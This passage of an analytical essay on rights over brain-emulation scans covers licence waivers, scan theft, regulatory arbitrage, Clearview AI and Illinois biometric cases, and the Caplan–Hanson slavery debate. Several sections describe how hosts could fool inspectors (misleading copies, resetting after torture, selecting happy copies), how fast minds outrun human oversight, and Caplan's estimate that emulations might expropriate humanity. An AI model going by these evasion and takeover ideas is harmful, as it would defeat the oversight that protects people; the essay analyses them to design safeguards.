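Real preservation agreements focus on whether to revive the client. Alcor's standard contract has long provided that Alcor will attempt revival when it judges this to be in the member's interest, guided by an optional statement of the member's preferences. Nectome's questions about uploading and custody are more direct, but they leave open how many copies a reviver may run, what work the copies may do and whether a copy could stop. A client who ticks "yes" to uploading may never be asked about these limits. In 1994 Hanson suggested that cryonics patients might want to give explicit permission for uploading. Without further conditions, that permission would be the broadest waiver in this section, and it might not be used until a century after the signer's death.

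### A waiver rule for scans

A rule for scans could combine the strongest parts of these laws:

1. Nobody can give up the power to withdraw permission, and any clause that tries to remove it is void, whenever the person signed it and whichever country's law governs the contract.
2. A licence names the work, the organisation that will direct it and the largest number of copies. Any other use, or a new owner, needs a new licence.
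3. A licence lasts one year from its own start date, however recently the host started each copy.
4. It lapses unless a copy that has done the work for at least six months agrees to renew it, together with Ann or her trustee.
5. A copy that refuses to renew, or refuses deletion, keeps enough computer time to go on living, at reduced speed if necessary, and the host pays.

This would have helped Coy and Lee, since neither could have faced more than a year of videos he disliked. It would also stop an interior ministry from buying Ann's licence out of a bankruptcy. The copy deciding whether to renew would know what the work was like, which Ann could not have known beforehand, and it could refuse without dying.

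A host determined to get around the limits of a waiver would begin by describing the named use vaguely. It might write "protection of revenue and public order", which suggests customs work but also covers riot policing. A regulator could reject vague wording, but the host could then use precise words and mislead the copies about what they were doing. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend some of their time in simulations that they cannot tell from reality. A copy that had spent six months questioning detainees might therefore believe it had been in a training exercise, and willingly sign for another year.

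The host would also control everything the renewing copy knew. It could run two hundred copies for six months, give some of them pleasant colleagues and good news, and present the happiest one to renew the waiver. If the law let a trustee pick the copy at random, the host could make all two hundred happy and withhold outside news from them.

Relabelling would be harder to prevent. Record companies called musicians employees to benefit from one clause, and a host could retrain a copy slightly and claim it as a new product of its own engineers. The law would need a test for how much a host must change a mind before it stops being Ann's, and the host would have the best experts. A trustee could argue that any mind derived from her scan is still hers, but would first have to prove the connection using files that only the host held.

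A ruler might not need any of these tricks, because he could seize power before a one-year licence expires. If he hires ten thousand copies to guard public buildings in January and uses them to seize power in March, there may be no independent court left to enforce the licence's end when the year is up.

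## Theft and copying in permissive jurisdictions

Unlike a ruler who keeps Ann's copies running after her licence ends, a thief never gets a licence, and neither does a company in a country whose law gives Ann no say over her scan. The sixth premise is that someone can find unauthorised copies and stop them. Inspectors might catch a licensed host that cheats, but they cannot enter a data centre in another country, and they may not know it exists.

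### One stolen file

In 1994 Hanson warned that an emulation who lost even one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies "tortured into working as slaves in various hidden corners". A thief needs to steal the file only once, and each new slave then costs no more than the computer that runs it. Nobody can cancel a stolen scan the way a bank cancels a stolen payment card, and deleting the original would leave the stolen copy untouched.

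Stealing a brain model would be much easier than capturing and selling slaves was. In a later review of the history of slavery on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that most slaves were captured in war, and captors could profit only by delivering them to a place where someone could use them. A thief could send a model of Ann's brain, at 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, abroad in one to two and a half days over a connection of 100 gigabits a second, or carry it out on 45 to 90 large hard drives. Sending the raw images of the brain over the same connection would take about 5,000 years, so thieves would want the finished model.

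If some government allowed slavery, one stolen file could supply the whole slave sector that Hanson described, but it is less clear that theft would be profitable. Shulman expects the incentive for piracy to be greater than for any software today, because emulated labour would make up much more of a business's costs. But a thief still has to pay for the computers. If a copy's wage is $20,550 a year and its computer costs $20,000, a thief saves at most $550 a copy, less than 3 per cent. Hanson similarly told io9 that slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence. A ruler has other reasons to steal a file, since it may already have passed somebody else's loyalty tests and the person scanned has given no permission that they could later withdraw.

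Some people's scans would be worth stealing even if the copies did no work. Hanson mentions torturing a stolen copy to extract secrets. A government that obtained the scan of an exiled opposition leader could question a fresh copy every morning about who had been helping her, and no copy would remember what earlier ones had revealed.

The risk of theft grows with the number of hosts. Suppose each host has a 1 per cent chance each year of having Ann's file stolen, independent of the others. Over ten years, the chance of at least one theft is about 10 per cent with one host, 26 per cent with three and 87 per cent with twenty. Licensing rival companies prevents any one of them from having exclusive use of the best inspector, but it also creates more copies that could be stolen.

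### How a permissive country could pull ahead

Theft is unnecessary if a host can find a country that doesn't require permission. Hanson thought in 1994 that without a world government or strong agreements between states, a ban on emulation would only delay it until some other country went ahead. The same argument applies to a scan right strict enough to deter hosts.

Suppose Ann's country requires a licence for every copy and limits how long hosts may run it. A neighbouring country with an economy a tenth the size has no such rules. Hosts move there because they can copy whomever they like and delete copies that tire or object. More copies produce more goods, including computers to run further copies, so the neighbour's economy grows faster. Hanson told io9 that an economy of emulations could double every month, and that the few places that welcomed them early "would soon dominate the world".

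Shulman suggests that other governments could drop their own rules to keep up. If they didn't, the permissive country could spread its values as it grew stronger, by force if it chose, and with a large enough lead it could disarm the rest. He also thinks such a country might be more willing to fight. Ordinary people would regard a nuclear exchange that killed 90 per cent of them as a catastrophe, but copies willing to die for their shared aims could treat it much like their daily deletion and replacement. The threat of retaliation would then deter them much less.

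The argument depends heavily on the speed of growth. The table shows how long the neighbour would take to overtake Ann's country if her country grew by 3 per cent a year.

| Growth of the permissive neighbour | Time to overtake an economy ten times its size |
|---|---|
| Doubles every month | Just over three months |
| Doubles every year | About three and a half years |
| 10 per cent a year | 35 years |

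A legislature could respond to a rival that needed 35 years, but hardly to one that needed three months. Monthly doubling would require the rival to build chip factories, power stations and cooling systems at the same pace. Hanson's 1994 essay gives reasons to expect a slower start, since people learn most jobs by working alongside colleagues, and the first emulations would mostly have human colleagues and machinery designed for human speeds. He also warned that delay would make the eventual change more sudden and more unequal, because computers would keep improving in the meantime.

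The argument also assumes that granting the right would greatly reduce a country's output. In the customs example, a host that could not use Ann used Bea instead and lost 2 per cent of its output, which would not put a country far behind. It is therefore hard to argue both that refusing a scan has no effect on hosts and that respecting refusals would ruin a country's economy. Limits on how hosts treat the copies would reduce output more. Shulman thinks that deleting copies and restarting them from their most productive state might multiply output severalfold on short tasks, so a country that made this expensive could lose a lot of business.

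Scan files could be moved across borders, but a host in a permissive country might not need to take anyone's without consent. Hanson expects some emulations to offer themselves as "open source", free for anyone to copy and ready to do any task. The host could legally download one of these, so a person's right over her own scan would protect her but wouldn't slow the host.

The last assumption, that hosts can obtain enough computers anywhere, is probably the weakest, at least in the early years.

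### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI is the best available test of whether a person's rights over her data can follow it abroad. The American company copies photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of them, chiefly to police. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and receives other pictures of the same person, with links to where they appeared. The company claims to hold more than 60 billion photographs, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group.

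Five European regulators have fined Clearview AI. The European Data Protection Board published summaries of the Greek, French and Dutch decisions in *Hellenic DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros* (2022), *Facial recognition* (2023) and an undated notice. IAPP's *Italian DPA fines Clearview AI 20M euros* (2022) covers the Italian fine, and *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), a statement by the British regulator, the ICO, covers the British one.

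| Country | Date of decision | Fine | What the regulator ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 (announced in March) | €20 million | Delete the data of people in Italy and stop collecting it |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Comply with an enforcement notice |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Delete the data, stop collecting it and answer a complainant's request to see hers or his |
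| France | October 2022 | €20 million, then €5.2 million in April 2023 | Delete the data and stop collecting it without a legal basis |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million | Obey four orders to end the violations or pay further penalties |

France fined Clearview a second time for sending no proof, within the two months allowed, that it had obeyed the first decision. The four EU countries' fines total €95.7 million. Clearview called the Dutch decision "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable", according to Tech Monitor. In October 2025 noyb reported that Clearview had not challenged any of the four EU decisions and that the authorities had found no way to enforce them. The company had not paid, noyb says in The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

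heise online's *Clearview* explains part of the difficulty. Because the company has no office in the European Union, no single regulator is in charge of it. Each may impose a fine, but only on behalf of people in its own country.

Clearview did appeal in Britain, where the case has lasted more than four years. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that the regulator had no power to act against the company. In October 2025 a higher tribunal largely reversed this (DLA Piper, *ICO v Clearview*, 2025). It held that Clearview's work relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain, and that serving foreign police and governments doesn't put the company beyond the reach of British data law. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge on 19–21 October 2026, and press reports up to early December mention no judgment. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026)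 reports the company's argument that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business.

One question before the court is whether British law exempts a private foreign company because its clients are foreign states (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The campaign group Privacy International, which joined the case on the regulator's side, argues that only governments can claim such protection. A company that ran Ann's copies for another country's interior ministry would want the same exemption.

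Even if Clearview loses, the ruling might not help Ann. British and EU data laws cover a foreign company if it offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour. A host abroad that has Ann's copies inspect cargo does neither. A scan right would need a wider rule, such as one covering every scan of a resident wherever the host runs it. Regulators would still have the same trouble collecting fines.

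American courts have had more effect, since Clearview cannot ignore them. In 2022 it settled a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union under an Illinois law on biometric data. The settlement ended sales of its database to private organisations, according to Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years*. According to a Clearview AI press release, the company could still serve police and other government customers, and it paid $250,000 in legal fees and no damages. The Illinois law exempts government contractors. The settlement therefore left Clearview with the customers who matter most to anyone worried about concentrated power.

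People whose faces were in Clearview's database also sued as a group. According to the Seventh Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, early talks failed because Clearview, an undercapitalised start-up, could not pay a large sum immediately. The parties then agreed on a share of the company that would have paid out 23 per cent of its value if it went public or was bought, so the group would have profited from its growth. The agreement did not stop Clearview from collecting more faces, according to Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection*. In July 2026 the court set the agreement aside because of procedural problems, though it found nothing wrong in substance with the share or the lack of a ban on further collection, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026).

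Clearview is an imperfect comparison for anyone hosting emulations. It had little money and nothing in Europe for regulators to seize, so a larger company with European subsidiaries would probably be easier to control. In other ways Clearview was easier to control. It advertises its product, whereas a thief would hide his copies, and it doesn't claim state immunity, which a foreign ministry running its own copies would.

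### Replies that others would have to carry out

Ann can do very little by herself against a host abroad. The main responses to theft and permissive countries all depend on governments, chip makers or lawful hosts.

| Reply | Who has to act | What Ann can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on market access | Governments with large markets | A complaint, if she finds out about the copies |
| Control of chips and data centres | A few governments and manufacturers | A vote |
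| Treaties | Governments | A vote |
| Security against theft | Hosts, and regulators who check them | Her choice of host, or a refusal |

European data law works best against companies that want European customers. In May 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for transferring European users' data to the United States, and European privacy fines since 2018 have passed €7.1 billion, according to Anadolu's *Major fines, lawsuits against Big Tech over AI and data practices*. EU law allows personal data to leave the EU only if the destination protects it adequately or the exporter adds safeguards. A scan law could copy this rule. It could also ban the sale of goods or services made by unlicensed copies, so that a host abroad would have to prove where its labour came from.

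A government that cannot reach the host can also punish the customers it can reach. Fortune (2024) reported that the Dutch regulator banned the use of Clearview in the Netherlands and warned companies that worked with it of "hefty fines". The regulator's chairman also wanted to hold Clearview's managers personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, who could face prison, particularly if they travelled to Europe. The threat of prison might deter a wealthy host's executives more than a fine the company can ignore.

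Market access gives no influence over a ruler who uses copies for domestic policing, which doesn't depend on export customers. Its influence over others would also weaken if the permissive economy outgrew the strict one, though with growth of 10 per cent a year that would take decades. Politics may be a more immediate problem. President Trump has called EU fines on American technology firms discriminatory, and the law firm Dechert (2026) noted tensions in November between American and European regulators over cooperation in enforcing digital rules.

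Computers are harder to move and hide than files. The simulation at Fudan University ran at 1/120th of natural speed on 14,000 processors. If computing needs rose in proportion to speed, a single copy at full speed would need 1.68 million processors. At 500 watts each, they would draw 840 megawatts, which is most of the output of a large nuclear reactor and too much for a pirate to hide. Governments could also restrict the supply of chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. Governments that controlled these suppliers could refuse to supply countries that ran unlicensed copies, much as the United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since 2022. American prosecutors have, however, charged several people with smuggling those chips.

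This protection would fade as computers improved. Hanson told io9 to picture emulations living in "a few huge tall hot cities", with pipes for cooling fluid taking up half the space, and a satellite could find those. But his 1994 essay, which assumed computers built from molecular machinery, estimated that an emulation running 260 times faster than a person would need about 16 watts. A million copies would then use 16 megawatts, no more than many factories use, and Hanson imagined billions of them in one high-rise building. Chip controls could therefore help temporarily, while emulation was expensive. They would also leave a handful of governments deciding who could run copies at all, and some of those governments might want an army of copies themselves.

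A treaty would bind the permissive country itself, if it signed. Shulman describes in detail how one might work, using joint inspection teams made up of copies from each state. Publicly available software would protect the inspectors from tampering. They would all watch the same sensor feeds and could send only short, public messages, to prevent hidden codes. Shulman supposes that states could extend the system until it amounted to a single global authority. Hosts would then have nowhere to move to, but this would also be the greatest concentration of power of any arrangement discussed here, and he accepts that the authority might have objectionable values. A country that expected to win the race would have little reason to join, and Hanson thought that even under a world government people might secretly copy emulations and use cryptography to hide them.

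How well chip controls would work also depends on computer security, about which Eckersley and Sandberg were tentatively hopeful, because a thief who hijacked someone else's processors would avoid both the controls and the cost. Hanson suggested a physical body with a "skull" rigged to destroy itself if anybody broke in. The equivalent in a data centre would be a processor that keeps the file encrypted and erases the key if anyone tampers with the hardware. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken several such designs, and a thief in a permissive country would have the same access.

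The law can make hosts take security seriously. Ashfords' *The Security Duty* (2026) describes a cyber-attack on the British retailer DSG, in which an intruder installed malware on 5,390 tills and collected personal information about 14 million people. The regulator fined DSG £500,000, the maximum at the time, and a tribunal halved it. DSG argued that much of the stolen card data was not personal data in the attacker's hands because it carried no names. The Court of Appeal decided in 2026 that a company must protect any data from which it can identify people, even if the thief can't. Under that ruling, a host could not excuse the theft of a brain scan by saying that the thief didn't know whose it was. But British data law protects only the living, so the host would have no duty under it to someone who had died in the scanning.

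A host could also slow theft by limiting its bandwidth, because the file is so large. Ann's copies need little bandwidth to submit customs reports, so the company could limit its outside connection to one gigabit a second. Stealing her model through that connection would take four to eight months, which would give the company time to notice, though DSG's intruder went unnoticed for nine months.

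## Enforcement by people who are not emulations

A host with a registered office is easier to find than a thief, and it has assets to lose. Officials would still have to learn what it does to its copies and act in time to stop it. That could be hard, because copies can run much faster than people and a host can hurt them without leaving a trace. Judges and voters may not care what happens to software, and some may profit from it.

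### A 90-day case that lasts 246 years

A host can speed up a copy by giving it more processors. Suppose the company runs one of Ann's copies at a thousand times human speed, and the copy asks a court to take it off interrogation work. Even if the court decided the case in 90 days, the copy would wait about 246 years of its own time. An emergency order issued within 24 hours would reach it after nearly three years, and a trustee who answered every message within an hour would leave it waiting six weeks each time.

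Speed also complicates even a simple rule such as a one-year licence. If the law counts calendar time, the copy works for a thousand years of its own time before the licence lapses. If the law counts the copy's own time, the licence lapses in less than nine hours, and Ann or her trustee must consider a renewal nearly three times a day.

Courts could avoid most of the delay by pausing the copy until they decide. A paused copy experiences nothing, and the host can use the processors for something else. The saved state is also evidence. The pause would have to begin automatically when the copy complains, because the copy would live through years in the day a judge might take to order it. Hosts would then have another reason to pick templates that seldom complain.

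The gap matters less in work that involves people. An emulated border guard running at a thousand times human speed would spend nearly all her time waiting for travellers to respond, and if cost rises in proportion to speed, her computer would cost $20 million a year instead of $20,000. Hosts would have more use for fast copies in work done entirely on a computer, such as reading intercepted messages or planning a coup. A team running at that speed could do a year's planning overnight.

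### Abuse that leaves no evidence

Hanson noted in 1994 that someone could torture an emulation without leaving any direct physical evidence. A beaten prisoner has bruises and remembers the beating. The company could save the state of Ann's copy at noon, hurt the copy until it gave up what the company wanted, delete it, and restart from the noon file. The restored copy would have no memory of the torture and would sincerely tell an inspector that nothing had happened. Hanson also thought emulations might have more conscious control over their faces than people do, so an inspector might learn less from their expressions.

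Running a copy uses processor time and electricity, so a log that the host could not alter would show that a copy ran from noon until one and that somebody then deleted that hour from it. The log would not show whether the deletion hid cruelty or was one of the routine resets that Shulman describes, so the law would have to require the host to explain each deletion. The deleted states would be much stronger evidence if the host kept them, but each could fill a rack of disks, and a host that resets a thousand copies a day could not store them all.

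A legislature could remove the need to prove suffering by making it an offence to run a copy without a licence. Ann would then have to show only that a copy existed without her permission. Illinois has a similar rule for fingerprints and faces.

### Caplan and Hanson on slavery

Good evidence achieves little if the people who see it don't care. In an exchange with Hanson in 2016, Caplan predicted that a large majority of emulations would in effect be slaves, with little human personality. He argued that human empathy evolved mainly to help people cooperate with one another, so people feel a little for other mammals and would feel hardly anything for emulations, and human legal systems would reflect this. Humans would choose whose brains to copy and the conditions the copies woke up in, and could choose to enslave them. A host could start a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons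 to excel, and threaten every later copy with pain if it fell short of their results. Because hosts would select for docility, Caplan saw little risk of organised rebellion.

In a follow-up post, Caplan (2016) said he expected people to treat emulations worse than they treat animals, roughly as they treat characters in a video game. He cited episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which attitudes change as soon as people learn that somebody is a machine. A reader objected that fiction is very weak evidence, and doubted people would be so harsh to machines that could beg for their lives and contact their local representatives. Caplan also doubts that emulations would be conscious. If they aren't, he thinks his scenario is a great outcome, because humans would be rich and nobody would suffer.

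Hanson's *Caplan Debate Status* replies that the first scans would be destructive, so the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or die against their will. This is a good reason to think that the earliest volunteers would regard emulations as people, but it is little evidence of what voters who are not scanned would think. Hanson's *My Caplan Turing Test* adds that, according to research in law and economics, efficiency usually decides who wins in court and sympathy has a minor influence. That would not necessarily help Ann's copies, since a judge who cared about efficiency might let a productive host continue.

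Hanson mainly replies that slavery is seldom the most efficient way to organise complex work. In his review of the history on Overcoming Bias, he writes that dictating each action and threatening pain suited work such as rowing galleys and picking cotton. In jobs that needed attention or creativity, owners more often let slaves decide the details and keep some of the income. Some people only had to pay off a debt and could otherwise choose their own work. Hanson expects most emulations to do complex jobs and thinks debt would serve their owners about as well as slavery. He concedes that the harder it is to change jobs, the more a worker resembles a slave, which matters if a copy's host also controls its computer.

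Hanson also argued that slaves were usually a minority, about 10 per cent of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that parts of the review were wrong or contestable. The figure for the South is too low, because the 1860 census counted nearly four million slaves among about twelve million people in the slave states.

Caplan replied that research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists, he wrote, could not flee, worked under threat of death, and quickly built a bomb. He attributed the low output of Soviet and Nazi camps to their purpose, which was to crush enemies. In his view, earlier slave owners offered rewards as well as threats because they didn't know what each slave could do. An owner who executed everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill nine-tenths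 of his slaves. The owner of many copies of one well-tested person would know what to demand, so he would seldom punish anyone for missing an impossible target.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson argued that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical labour. He thought the best comparison for emulations was the few hundred most productive people alive today, who are not motivated by torture. He also argued that hosts would give docility such priority only if rebellions were frequent and costly, in which case free workers would have the advantage. Much of Caplan's disagreement with *The Age of Em* depends on whether emulations would be robot-like. Caplan checked a sample of the book's pages and called them 80 per cent wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson calculated from Caplan's own verdicts that the figure was 63 per cent, or 31 per cent if emulations were not robot-like.

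Caplan's Soviet case is a single example, and it doesn't isolate the effect of fear well, because the scientists also had stolen American designs and the prospect of large rewards. Hanson's history is much broader, but no slave owner in it could test one slave and then copy him.

In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey argued that human owners would have trouble supervising emulations. If an owner checks on them once a day, the workers experience several years between checks. McCluskey compared them to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries, and said slavery did not work well under such conditions. He thought the gap could be millennia for top managers, who would run even faster. He also argued that a company that kept its managers under close human control would be too static to compete with one that gave them discretion.

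The host could get around some of this by appointing copies as overseers, or by resetting workers every hour so they have no time to plan. McCluskey accepted that owners might know their workers' abilities well if the tasks were uniform, and the jobs most useful to a ruler may be uniform. Hanson's examples of work under full control include advancing on a simple front line, and he describes drafted soldiers as slave-like. So even if he is right about most emulations, Ann's copies could still be soldiers with no way to refuse.

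Enforcing a right depends less on a jury's sympathy if the right belongs to Ann rather than to her copies. While she is alive, the jury only has to believe that a company used something of hers without permission. If the scanning killed her, a trustee would appear in court instead, and the jury would have to care about the software he represents.

### Voters who profit from copies

People who do care may find that enforcement costs them money. Caplan, in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, expects biological humans to be immensely prosperous and to stay in charge of politics and business, as long as emulations are robot-like. He also expects emulations to own nothing. Every citizen with a share in a host would then gain from cheap copies, and the copies would have no money or votes to use in objecting.

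In the customs example, a citizen received $1,600 a year when 50 million people owned the hosts equally. If limits on how hosts treat copies cut profits by a quarter, she would lose $400 a year. Officials who taxed copies at $10,000 each would also lose money by enforcing the rules, since finding and stopping 100,000 unlicensed copies that had been paying the tax would cost the treasury $1 billion. Caplan adds that treating emulations better becomes more expensive as their economy grows, so a legislature could probably pass strict rules most easily early on.

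Customs inspectors who had lost their jobs to copies would not gain. They would want strict enforcement, and they would be easier to organise than shareholders with $400 at stake. Hanson also expects the share of income that humans control to fall slowly, which would leave some emulations with money to spend on lawyers and lobbyists.

### What happened in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is the nearest test of whether people can enforce such a right themselves. It requires companies to give notice and get written consent before they collect a fingerprint, voiceprint or scan of a face, iris or hand, but it doesn't cover brain scans. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally, plus lawyers' fees. In 2019 the Supreme Court of Illinois held that people can sue without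 showing actual injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Limiting Damages Applies Retroactively* (2024).

The Institute for Legal Reform, a business group critical of the act, found hardly any suits before 2016. The National Law Review counts more than 1,500 suits since the 2019 ruling. Meta, Google and TikTok alone have paid over $800 million in settlements (Lopez, Hasan and Cowley, 2026, *3rd Circ. Decision Sheds Light On BIPA Bank Exemption*).

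Texas passed a similar law in 2009 but left enforcement to its attorney general. Facebook eventually faced claims under both laws for analysing faces in users' photographs to suggest whom to tag.

| | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Who sued | Users, as a class | The attorney general |
| Year of the suit | 2015 | 2022 |
| Settlement | $650 million | $1.4 billion, over five years |
| Who received the money | About 1.6 million users, $397 each | The state |

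The Texas suit was the first under the law, which had passed 13 years earlier, according to the law firm Hunton. Facebook had introduced the feature in 2011. The attorney general's office did not tell The Texas Tribune (2024) how the state would use the money. Texas has more than twice as many people as Illinois, so the two settlements were worth about the same per resident. The main difference was that people in Illinois did not have to wait for an official to act.

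Biometric Update's *After final approval in $650M biometric data privacy suit, Facebook seeks arbitration* reports that Facebook also agreed in the settlement to make face recognition opt-in and to delete some stored face templates. The judge did not approve the settlement until 2021, about six years after the case began. A copy running at a thousand times human speed would experience a case of that length as about 6,000 years.

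The damages eventually became large enough to frighten legislators. In a 2023 case against the restaurant chain White Castle, the state's supreme court ruled that a company broke the law every time it scanned an employee's finger without consent. White Castle estimated that it could owe $17 billion. The railway company BNSF had already faced a judgment of $228 million, or $5,000 for each of 45,600 violations. It later settled for $75 million. Three dissenting judges in the White Castle case thought that later scans of the same finger took nothing new from the employee.

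In 2024 the legislature agreed with the dissenters. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0769* limits each person to one recovery from a company that repeatedly collects the same data by the same method. The Senate passed it 46 to 13 and the House 81 to 30, according to Yovanic and Jacobsen (2024), in *Governor Pritzker Signs Amendment Limiting Damages To A Single Recovery*. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the limit to cases already under way, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had urged, but the Illinois Supreme Court could still disagree.

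The change was reasonable for fingerprints, but copying its wording into a scan law would be a serious mistake. A company that ran a million unlicensed copies of Ann might owe her only $5,000, because it would have wronged one person. Damages of $5,000 per copy would come to $5 billion. Ann could instead claim her actual losses, such as the licence fee she would have charged, but she would have to prove how many copies ran.

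Class actions also depend on having many claimants. Lawyers took the case against Facebook because 1.6 million people each had a small claim. A host running a million copies of one template has only one victim unless the law lets each copy sue. If it does, copies would be well suited to a tactic described in Squire Patton Boggs' *2025 Year-In-Review*, in which lawyers bring thousands of nearly identical arbitration claims and the company must pay millions in fees. The host could respond by deleting the claimants, unless a complaint automatically paused and preserved them.

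Lawsuits have continued since the amendment. Bott's *Union Pacific Loses Bid To Block BIPA Class Claims* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a judge certified a class of more than 22,000 truck drivers whose fingers the Union Pacific railroad had scanned. Barnes & Thornburg's *Seventh Circuit Rules BIPA Liability-Limiting Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) suggests that plaintiffs may now focus more on injunctions, which are court orders to stop a practice. An injunction would help Ann more than the money would.

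Lawsuits work better against some hosts and regulators against others. A company running copies for profit saves little by cheating, at most $550 a copy each year on the earlier figures for wages and computers. If it had a 5 per cent chance of being caught in any year, a penalty above $11,000 a copy would make cheating unprofitable on average. A ruler who wants copies to serve as police is not motivated by that saving, so the same penalty would not deter him. Regulators can inspect without waiting for a complaint, which matters when the victims forget, but they answer to the government that the scan right is supposed to restrain. A law that allowed both kinds of enforcement would let Ann sue when the regulator failed to act.

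### Human guardians and built-in limits

A guardian who does not depend on the host could check on the copies in person, but he could not visit them all often. Interviewing a thousand copies for ten minutes each would take him 21 eight-hour days, and each copy would have to slow to human speed to talk to him.

The guardian would do better to choose copies at random. If the host mistreated one copy in a hundred, interviewing 300 would give him a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one victim, however many copies there were in total. This works only if the victims remember the mistreatment. If the host reset them, he would have to sample entries in the machine's log and demand explanations, and the host would have much longer to prepare its answers than he would have to read them.

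Limits built into the machines could act as fast as the copies do. In his answer to Caplan's audit, Hanson mentions two technologies he expects emulations to use for security. One is an operating system whose core is mathematically proven to follow its specification. The other is a system based on capabilities, unforgeable digital permissions without which a program can do nothing. A processor could block a fifty-first copy of Ann from running unless both she and the copy that the host wanted to duplicate had signed a permission. Each copy could also have a permission, which the host could not revoke, to pause itself and message its guardian.

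The processor could count copies, measure their speed and enforce an expiry date, but it could not detect whether a copy was questioning a smuggler or a dissident. A mathematical proof covers only the software, while the host has physical access to the hardware. Caplan rejected Hanson's claim that well-designed computers can be secure against theft and assault. Someone would have to issue the permissions, and an agency that issued all of them could stop every copy in the country or start new ones for itself.

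### Emulated police

Shulman thinks governments might struggle to regulate emulations without emulated police officers. Emulated officers could interview a fast copy at its own speed, read logs as quickly as the host wrote them, and work inside the host's data centre. They might also care more about emulations than human officers would. McCluskey expected emulated managers to empathise with their emulated employees for the same reason that human managers empathise with human employees.

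But these police would be a large body of identical copies with power over everyone else, which is what the scan right is meant to prevent. Whoever chose the template would decide what the inspectors overlooked, and McCluskey's objection to slow owners applies equally to slow ministers. A minister who read the inspectors' reports once a day would be supervising people who had done nearly three years of work between readings.

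Small risks add up quickly at that speed. Caplan estimated that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance in one human year would be about 40 per cent, which assumes roughly a hundred generations a year. Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee. Regular resets would reduce this risk, but inspectors who forget everything each evening have to rely on their predecessors' notes, and therefore on whoever keeps those notes.

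Copying inspectors from several templates would make a team harder to corrupt. Suppose a host has a 10 per cent chance of finding an argument or bribe that wins over a given inspector. Three inspectors copied from the same state would probably all give in to it, so the chance of corrupting the whole team stays near 10 per cent. If the three came from unrelated people and judged independently, the chance would fall to 0.1 per cent. People share many weaknesses, so the real figure would be higher, but Shulman's rule that any member of a joint team can raise the alarm would still be far safer with a mixed team.

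The people whose brains were scanned to make the inspectors would also have scan rights, so they could withdraw the inspectors if a government used them against its opponents. A mixed force would also be harder to replace with copies of one loyal volunteer. The law could also limit inspectors to pausing a copy and publishing a short message, so that they could not start copies, delete them or arrest anybody. Human judges could then take their 90 days while the paused copy experienced nothing.

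A company would have to let such inspectors in, but a government that ran its own copies could refuse. Legislators often exempt government bodies from their laws. The Illinois act, for example, applies only to a "private entity", which it defines to exclude state and local agencies, courts and judges.
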